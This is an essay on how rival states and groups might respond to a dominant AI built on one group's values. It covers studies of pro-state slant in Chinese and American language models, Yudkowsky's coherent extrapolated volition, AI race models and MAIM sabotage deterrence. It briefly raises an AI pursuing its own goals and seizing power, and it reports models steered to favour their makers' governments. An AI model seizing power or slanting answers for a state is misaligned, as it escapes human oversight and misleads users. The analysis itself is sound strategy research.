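# How Rival Groups Respond to a Dominant AI Built on One Group's Values

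## What it means for a dominant AI to carry one group's values

A dominant AI system is an AI, or a family of AIs under one controller, so capable or so widely relied on that others cannot match or avoid it. Somebody decides how such a system behaves and what it treats as right or wrong. An excluded group is a state, community or faction whose values did not influence those decisions. Writers on AI strategy disagree about whether excluded groups would put up with the system, bargain over it, build a competitor, or attack. No AI fully dominates the world yet, but some of the conditions for dominance already exist.

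In April 2026 a researcher at CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies in Bratislava, asked Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, how Australia views the international order. The answer started with Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. This was one of 40 questions the researcher asked four Chinese models about 37 countries and territories. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), Kimi switched to official Chinese positions in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about one in four, whether or not the country was friendly to Beijing. Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM did so much less often. These figures should be treated with care because another AI scored the answers, each question ran only once, and the researcher reached the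 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace whose hosting companies may add their own instructions.

Many people build on these models, whose makers release the weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) so that anyone can download, run and modify them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its flagship language model and how Huawei markets DeepSeek with its cloud services in sub-Saharan Africa. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), the platform Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. These figures don't show how many people use the models, and they exclude closed models.

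### How values enter a model

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the opinions in that writing influence it. In post-training, the developer turns this "base model" into an assistant that answers questions in a particular way. The model can pick up values at either stage, including some that the developer doesn't share.

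Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied how state media can influence a model through its pre-training data. They searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and found matches in over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. They then gave Llama 2, an open American model, extra pre-training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After ten times as many articles, it switched from calling China autocratic to calling it a democracy.

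The same researchers looked for this influence in commercial models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, and human judges compared the answers without knowing which was which. The judges rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favorable to Beijing 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they did so about half the time. So a state that can fill the internet with text can influence a model it had no say in designing, and an American system can carry some of the Chinese state's views without anyone in America having chosen them.

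Post-training gives the developer more direct control. People compare pairs of answers, or another AI compares them using written principles, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The model's answers come to reflect the raters' tastes and the instructions the developer gave them. Many developers also guide this training with a model specification, which states how the model should behave and what it should value. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. If the developer publishes the specification, outsiders can at least criticize what it says.

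According to CEIAS, the China Media Project, a research group, investigated the instructions that Alibaba's Qwen3 produced when prompted about its own alignment. The instructions for questions about China included "Avoid any negative or critical statements," while for questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instruction was to be "neutral and objective."

Governments can also require AI services to carry particular values. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. According to CEIAS, a provider seeking approval submits a test of 2,000 questions, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It must also refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed registration.

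Such rules may change what models tell people. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, normally a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more timid in general. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one of the four released before the 2023 measures took effect. That fits an effect of regulation, but Pan and Xu state that their comparison doesn't prove one.

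### How far models lean towards their makers

Refusals are a crude sign of a model's values. A better test is to ask the model to take sides where its maker's country has an interest, and to compare its answers before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (*It's the Humans, Not the Data*, 2026) did this with seven pairs of open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each pair consisted of a base model and the assistant the company made from it. They wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, the second country shoots it down, and the first claims a navigation error. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the countries to cancel any preference for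 the first answer, and based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the two questions gave consistent readings.

Scores are in log-odds, where zero is neutral and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of a country. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The assistant version scored +2.91, or roughly 18 to 1. An instruction to be as neutral as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it. Across the seven families, post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The exception was Yi, from 01.AI.

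The Qwen result is solid and the general rule is plausible, but six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds. Coin tosses would give a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. A test that also takes the size of the shifts into account gives a stronger result (p = 0.032). However, only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and all the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. Bladon and Bent also could not tell whether Alibaba intended Qwen's pro-China leaning or got it as a side effect of training for something else.

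Larger models show a similar pattern in a more natural setting. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. They also found differences among the American models, mostly over progressive values.

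There is good evidence on the other side. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries a Swiss voting questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 landed in one narrow region left of the parliamentary centre, and country of origin made no detectable difference (p = 0.872). The evidence on both sides is compatible if national loyalties show up mainly on questions about a state's legitimacy or foreign policy, rather than on questions like a Swiss minimum wage. But a voter on the Swiss right who changed from an American to a Chinese model would get answers little closer to their own views. The leftward lean may not carry over to decisions, since leading models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right when Barmettler had them vote on 48 real Swiss referendums.

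### Two kinds of dominance

A system can dominate because many people depend on it. In one week of October 2026, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) on OpenRouter and American ones 18.97 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. OpenRouter serves mostly developers, so these figures are weak evidence of how ordinary people use chatbots. Wide use spreads a model's values through millions of small answers. It can also give the owner's government leverage, because a government can cut off a hosted service. Fortune (2026) mentions a brief ban in summer 2026 on overseas access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. But nobody can recall model weights that a foreign user has already downloaded, although Meinhardt and colleagues point out that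 users who run an open model on a foreign firm's cloud still depend on that firm.

Strategic superiority lets the AI's owner coerce others, including those who have never used the system. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

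Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents the argument that advanced AI might produce new weapons, as well as cyberattacks that completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and that the leader could then hold its position indefinitely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains why this would be difficult. The leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's credible threat to strike back, and if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, being first might confer no decisive military advantage.

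*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that an AI that would overwhelm a country equipped with today's systems might not overwhelm one whose AI is only slightly behind. This may not hold if AI speeds up its own development and turns a small lead into a large one, which the paper accepts as a key uncertainty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the system may have goals of its own and seize power for itself. In that case it would not carry its builders' values either, and they would be excluded along with the other groups.

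### Who is excluded, and what they can do

A rival great power with its own laboratories, intelligence services and perhaps nuclear weapons can try to catch up, and can do serious damage if it concludes that it won't succeed. A weaker state usually has neither option, but it can choose between suppliers, regulate its own market and act together with others. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, warned in a 2026 report cited by CEIAS that DeepSeek conceals key information about Estonian security and inserts Chinese propaganda.

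The system may protect a community or faction inside the builder's own country from foreign enemies while teaching that group's children values the group rejects. The group has no army, but it may have influence through elections, courts and the market. A political faction may also one day win control of the government that oversees the system, so exclusion need not be permanent.

The possible responses run from mild to violent:

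| Response | What the excluded group does | Hirschman's term |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Uses the system or lives with its owner's lead | Loyalty, or neither |
| Bargaining | Offers something in return for a say, a share or a guarantee | Voice |
| Pressure | Uses law, publicity or protest to force changes to the system | Voice |
| Refusal | Bans the system or stops using it | Exit |
| Rival project | Builds or joins another system | Exit |
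| Sabotage | Damages the project short of open war | Neither |
| War | Attacks the owner with armed force | Neither |

The terms in the last column come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about how people respond when a firm or organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which is exit, or stay and complain, which is voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and can give voice time to work. A believable threat to leave makes complaints more effective, but easy exit can also weaken them. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because its most dissatisfied customers switched to trucks instead of demanding better service.

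Groups can combine these responses. A state might use a foreign model while paying for a domestic one. Singapore's choice of Qwen is a partial exit, because a developer can retrain an open model on local material but may still rely on its maker for the next version. Exit works much less well against strategic superiority, because a country that stops using a rival's chatbot is still exposed to that rival's military power. If voice fails too, acceptance is almost the only peaceful response left in the table, so predictions of violence depend heavily on the kind of dominance.

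Four views compete over which responses to expect:

- Exclusion itself gives people a reason to fight, so a dominant AI should serve everyone, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.
- Rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance, and the threat of this will deter such bids, a claim known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).
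- Rivals will accept another group's lead if it offers them enough.
- Each group will build or control its own "sovereign" AI so as not to depend on anyone else's.

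## First view: exclusion gives people a reason to fight, so the AI should serve everyone

A group that expects someone else's AI to decide the future according to values the group doesn't share has a reason to stop that AI while it still can. On the first view, the builder can remove much of this reason by giving the AI a goal that counts everyone's wishes. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is for box B.

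CEV applies the same idea to everyone alive. The AI would model each person as they would be if they knew more, had more time to think, and were closer to the person they wish they were. It would also model how people would influence one another as they grew up together. Then it would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

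He proposed CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for asking humanity what should replace it, not as a permanent government. While writing the paper, he decided that even the weighting rules above might not belong in CEV.

Most of Yudkowsky's seven aims for the design concern safety and moral progress, but one is to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the starting design. A related aim is to avoid hijacking humanity's future, since the programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

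Another reason he thought such fights were pointless was that nobody in 2004 knew how to make a very powerful AI pursue any chosen goal, so the builder's values would hardly affect the result. He thought terrorists who built one would probably fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and well-meaning academics would fill it with tiny smiley faces. This argument is weaker now that developers can push a model's opinions in a particular direction, as the Qwen results suggest, though that is still far from controlling a superintelligence.

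### The al-Qaeda programmers

People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote the AI. He turned the question into a thought experiment about what advice enemies could give each other. He first imagines Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Nobody else wants the programmers to listen to Dennis, but they can't recommend themselves, because Yudkowsky promises to delete the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. He then asks what general policy people would recommend.

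The al-Qaeda version goes like this:

1. The terrorists are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems. They keep their usual morals, including the wish to destroy Israel and the United States, but they know they aren't wise and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake.
2. One of them suggests imagining an atheist American Jew who is writing a superintelligence. What advice would stop even him from ruining that future? They should follow the same advice, since they are sinners too.
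3. Another proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. He would never do that, and he might misread it if he did. The advice has to work for someone who is deeply wrong without knowing it, and the only way to sell it to him is to point out that he would want the terrorists to follow it as well.
4. So they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had thought longer.
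5. They would still worry that his errors run too deep for this to work. They can't tell him to include only Muslims, so they tell him to include the whole world.
6. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim. They would therefore ask him to extrapolate quite far, to the point where they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam.

Yudkowsky also asks what advice he would give terrorists who were building such an AI, and he follows that advice himself. An AI that served any group smaller than humanity would have to favour some people over others, and the other side would never accept that as general advice.

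The argument depends on people being cautious and willing to reason this way. Yudkowsky set aside projects that simply want to take over the world and those that never suspect they might be wrong. He said he didn't know whether the remaining projects would still have a reason for conflict. He thought they would probably agree that they didn't know either, and could agree not to care as long as they didn't know. At the time he knew of at most one project that cautious, so he couldn't check.

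The two sides also accept extrapolation for incompatible reasons. The terrorists expect it to lead to Islam, and the atheist expects it to lead to something else. At least one side will be disappointed, but they stay at peace because neither knows the result yet.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page last updated in 2023, presents avoiding such conflict as an advantage of an AI that serves everyone. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would like a figure halfway between. Both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, especially before it announces a result. Yudkowsky also argues that "everyone" is a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out. Alice can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow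 Alice's extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, because she would have to show that hers are closer to Carol's, and it would be simpler to include all three people.

One participant in *Superintelligence 23*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, objected that a rational, self-interested person would instead want the AI to serve the smallest group that still includes himself. That seems right for someone who can choose the group and get away with it. Including everyone is a good strategy for a selfish builder only if the people left out could withhold something the builder needs or do serious damage. A builder with a decisive strategic advantage has only moral reasons to include everyone.

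### Bostrom's common good principle

Bostrom tentatively favoured CEV in *Superintelligence*, but he also made a more ordinary political case for sharing the benefits. *Superintelligence 28*, from the same reading group, summarises his chapter on collaboration, in which he argues that several projects close to a large prize may all sacrifice safety to get there first. Working together would let them slow down and share ideas about safety. It would also reduce the damage from conflict over the race and make a fair outcome more likely.

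Bostrom thought the winner might lose less by sharing than it appears. Most people benefit much less from a second fortune than from their first, so a winner with enormous resources could give most of them away and hardly notice. He added that this may be less true in future, for example if money can buy extra years of life rather than more entertainment than anyone has time for.

The best time to agree is early, when nobody knows who will come out ahead, but few people then think the matter important enough to negotiate over. For this period, Bostrom suggested the "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The principle is much vaguer than CEV. It includes no procedure for identifying those ideals and gives nobody a vote. Rival governments could easily agree to it but later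 disagree about whether one of them had broken it.

A participant in the reading group predicted that everyone would support the principle until somebody got ahead, and that the leader would then refuse to share with its enemies. The participant proposed entangling the projects early enough that none could break away, which would work only if shared control could hold rivals together.

### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

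Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model part of this argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

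A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its expected payoff from winning is then almost *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up. Overtaking pays only if

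*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1. This is the highest level it can choose without losing the race, and a lower level would add risk for no benefit.

The table shows results for a lead of 0.2, except in the last column, which averages over all possible leads. That average uses Armstrong and colleagues' formula for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

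| Enmity | Leader's safety (lead of 0.2) | Chance of disaster (lead of 0.2) | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 19% |

The leader can take full safety precautions once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Lower enmity therefore lets a leader with a smaller lead do the same, but if two teams are exactly level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

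More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing how capable the teams are can also raise the risk. If neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance falls to 50% at full enmity and to zero at an enmity of 0.5. This fits Bostrom's advice to make agreements before anyone knows who is winning.

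Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They don't discuss CEV, but it could also reduce enmity. A team that trusted its rival to build an AI serving everyone would lose little by coming second, so its enmity would be close to zero.

The percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Each team's capability is independent of the others' and equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own choice. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

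In comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and speed are so opposed. Customers may prefer safer companies, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If so, hostile teams would have less reason to skimp on safety.

I find no such easy fix for another gap.

The model includes cutting corners on safety but leaves out violence. It predicts perfect safety when one team is very far ahead, because the runner-up can't win and stops trying. A real hostile state with no hope of catching up might turn to sabotage or war instead. The model therefore supports the claim that enmity makes rivals reckless in a close race, but it is little help in predicting what a team with no chance of winning would do.

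### Who decides what "everyone" means

Someone still has to choose whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them and how far to go. Yudkowsky concedes in the 2004 paper that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argues that these would be technical choices about mathematics and training, not choices about political parties or who gets Alsace-Lorraine. Some random number in the program might make you ruler of Australia, he says, but nobody could tell which number, so nobody would have a reason to fight over it.

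Unlike a dice roll, some of the other choices have effects that people can predict. One vote per living person favours populous societies. Extrapolating what people would want if they had more facts and arguments may look neutral to a philosopher, but much less so to someone who believes that moral truth comes from revelation.

A reader's comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, another copy of Yudkowsky's reference page, lists rival ways to divide the votes. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive. Bob would add every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights based on current influence. Dennis wants to count the dead, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these options stands out enough to settle the disagreement.

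The same comment makes what I'd call the most damaging point against CEV as a peace plan.

Equal votes would drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to build the AI or block it. The obvious way to prevent conflict is to give each party enough influence that it gains nothing by defecting. But that means weighting people by how much trouble they could cause, which most people would not consider fair.

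Yudkowsky defends "everyone alive" as a simple choice that covers all the participants in current politics. He leaves out animals and the dead partly because they can't get angry and withdraw their support. Babies and uncontacted tribes can't do so either, but he includes them, mainly because ignoring them would be a rotten thing to do. That reason is moral, while the first is strategic, and a great power asked to accept one vote per person could notice that the strategic reason favours giving it more votes.

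A possible reply is that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that nobody would need to care about their exact share. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But the reply doesn't work for people who care about how everyone else lives, because their wishes can conflict however rich the world becomes.

### Including people who want to harm others

Yudkowsky saw early on that a collective procedure might harm a minority. Suppose that 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because the al-Qaeda programmers would object to his list just as he would object to theirs, and because he expected that if he listed ten rights,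 he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would add a bill of rights themselves.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) shows how easily an AI could harm a minority even if it counts everyone's votes. In its example, the AI always picks the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote, and a united 51% of the population would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer. The AI then hurts the 49% as much as it can, even though the majority barely cares. In ordinary politics, such a majority would drop the idea rather than risk a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI could carry it out at no risk to the majority. A minority that foresaw this would have strong reason to fight the AI, even though the AI officially included it.

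One remedy gives each person a delegate in a kind of parliament, where the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the final vote. Bostrom designed this procedure for one person torn between several moral theories, and Yudkowsky borrowed it for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Even a small group might win the lottery, so the majority has to offer it something, and the 51% would back down at once.

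Unfortunately, the lottery also rewards malice. Cederborg's example is Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. The worse the things Bill would do if he won, the more the other delegates will concede to him in return for not doing them. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed and gave figures. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that heaven scores +1, hell −100 and getting nothing 0. Even if the other 99% would all choose heaven for one another, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of them. They would do slightly better to give the 1% the whole future in return for being left alone, which scores 0. Yudkowsky accepted that this rules out the lottery as a starting point for bargaining.

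Another fix would forbid any action that makes even one person worse off. Cederborg replies that among billions of people, everything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the delegates would have nothing left to vote on. A rich enough AI could compensate many of the losers, but the rule gives everyone a veto, so it fails if even one person refuses every offer.

Cederborg suggests that each person should have real influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. He considers this necessary for safety, though far from sufficient. A libertarian questioner made a similar request to Yudkowsky in 2004, asking that minorities at least have power over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one later, but could not move back, so building in individual control at the start would lock in the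 programmers' philosophy. His argument has some merit, but a threatened minority would have to risk horrific treatment to keep humanity's options open, and few minorities seem likely to agree to that.

Yudkowsky's later page offers a backup plan. The AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes. The extrapolated selves of the project's contributors then vote on the result, with votes weighted by how much each contributed. If they vote no, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors vote no again, the AI shuts down. Anyone who would have excluded others has little standing to complain about the filter. But the contributors have a veto that other people lack. A rival state whose citizens contributed nothing would see a foreign project deciding whether the result of extrapolating humanity's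 wishes was acceptable.

### Trusting an answer nobody has seen

Even a perfect extrapolation could horrify the people it represents. Yudkowsky compares them to Americans from 1800 seeing the country in 2000. Some would be appalled that the federal government had forced abolition on the states, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He thinks some part of a good future is guaranteed to shock people today in the same way.

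This matters because people living now would do the fighting, and they would act on their present values. A religious community is unlikely to give up its children's faith just because a computer predicts that wiser versions of its members would approve. Yudkowsky himself says that CEV would have no moral authority and that he would feel no duty to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

His better reply is that the design should produce few such shocks. He wants the AI to be slow to impose things people can't yet understand, to look ahead for outcomes they would regret, and preferably to set a few background rules rather than manage individual lives. He also wants people's direct votes to count for more as they grow wiser. These features would make CEV much easier to live with, but several are his hopes for what humanity would choose, and the starting design doesn't guarantee them.

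Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before it took effect and say only yes or no. That might catch a terrible mistake, but it would also tempt whoever looked to reject an outcome because their own side had lost. He would rather the al-Qaeda programmers didn't find out that everyone ends up an atheist. He wants them "to think of Islam triumphant, and not be tempted to meddle." So the check that safety requires may threaten peace, and rival groups would also have good reason to fight over who gets to be the judge.

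Yudkowsky now considers CEV far too difficult for a first attempt. He recommends starting with a limited AI that carries out specific tasks and gets humanity out of immediate danger, and leaving CEV for afterwards. Excluded groups would then have to trust whoever controlled the limited AI to keep the promise to implement CEV, so he suggests setting up commitments and checks in advance.

In the discussion under his post, Cederborg describes how this could go wrong even under international control. In his example, the limited AI obeys only the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision. The five have agreed on a design for its successor but want more time to test it. If a new political movement then looks likely to take power in one of the five countries, the current governments may have to launch the successor at once, without further testing, or lose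 the chance for good.

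## Second view: rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance

On the second view, a great power will try to disable any foreign project that seems close to giving one country sole control of a superintelligence, whatever values the builders announce. Even if the builders intend the AI to serve everyone, they have to build it somewhere, and other governments won't take their word for what it will do. Builders who expect sabotage may decide not to attempt such a project.

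*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, sets out this view. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the view mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without suffering terribly itself.

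### Why no great power would sit still

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government has a reason to stop a rival nearing superintelligence, even if it can't tell whether the rival will keep control of the AI. The rival may keep control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, or it may lose control, and then the AI endangers everyone. Either outcome threatens the government's survival.

Wildeford and Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that leads in AI are short. They thought China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a few months could be decisive in an "intelligence recursion", when AI carries out all the research needed to build better AI.

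Sabotage also has to be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. They consider security at most labs remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and effort they need for the race.

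The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. A state that starts with the milder attacks gives its rival several chances to back down. The authors hope for a stalemate in which each power could wreck the others' projects, so none makes an open bid for dominance. The basic version needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and enforcement later. They expect the threat of attack to make these easier to negotiate, because wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce.

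### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make two independent claims. One is a forecast that great powers, which can already cripple one another's AI projects, will do so if a rival gets too far ahead. The other is that governments should keep their projects vulnerable to such sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs the two, and a commenter on their article, apparently one of the paper's authors, conceded that the paper could have been clearer. According to the commenter, today's huge data centres happen to make projects easy to disrupt. That will change if developers learn to train models on scattered or buried hardware, unless governments agree to keep computing power concentrated and unfortified.

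Even if the forecast is right, the recommendation could be a mistake, for example if sabotage led to nuclear war. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, compares three outcomes: a war that goes nuclear, a joint slowdown by the United States and China, and an unopposed American race. The value of the slowdown or the race is the chance of solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend) multiplied by the value of the future that follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown raises that chance from 30% to 60%. An American who thinks a future shared with China is half as good as one under American dominance should then value the slowdown and the race equally, before counting any risk of war.

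People who disagree about these values should want opposite policies. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should favour remote data centres, which a rival could disable with little loss of life, and less than the strongest cybersecurity. Those who want America to race should favour hardened, dispersed facilities and a credible commitment to retaliate severely.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney restates the forecast as three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. The roles could be reversed. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of their paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine China in the lead and ask how the United States might respond.

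1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about 70%.
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

For China, losing nearly all its power means that the Communist Party falls or that the country stops being a great power. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, and thinks AI that improves itself over months or years would give China time to notice. Much faster progress might surprise China, and much slower progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise every Chinese nuclear weapon. Influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models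 will lead to superintelligence.

The case for the second premise is that governments will take large risks to protect their sovereignty, and that an American promise of good behaviour would be hard to enforce once America was dominant. But China may hold back from sabotage because it fears retaliation or trusts its ability to catch up. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, but physical attacks on another country's civilian data centres would break sharply with existing norms.

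As for the third, Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably agree to slow its own AI as well. But giving in could make the US government look weak at home. Washington might also think Beijing was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action.

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The other rows of the table change one or two of these estimates.

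| Assumption | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | All three hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| China certainly expects to lose its power | 100% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| China certainly acts | 70% | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| The United States certainly backs down | 70% | 60% | 100% | 42% |
| China is half as likely to act | 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| Both governments are more stubborn | 70% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

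Even if any one of MAIM's premises is assumed to be true, the combined probability is still below 50%. The last row matters because, as Delaney notes, premises 2 and 3 are linked. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so an American threat of severe retaliation could make both premises less likely.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but the second premise already requires a delay of that length. On Delaney's numbers, the chance of such a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% makes more sense as the chance that China acts and the United States then backs down. That leaves about 17% for the more dangerous case in which China acts and the United States refuses to back down.

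Supporters of MAIM most want fear of sabotage to persuade Washington not to race. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, but the calculation doesn't count that as a success, because China would never have to attack and the second premise would be false. So 25% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the threat changes American behaviour, even if each of the three numbers is reasonable.

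### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an obvious red line, good warning of an attack, and weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

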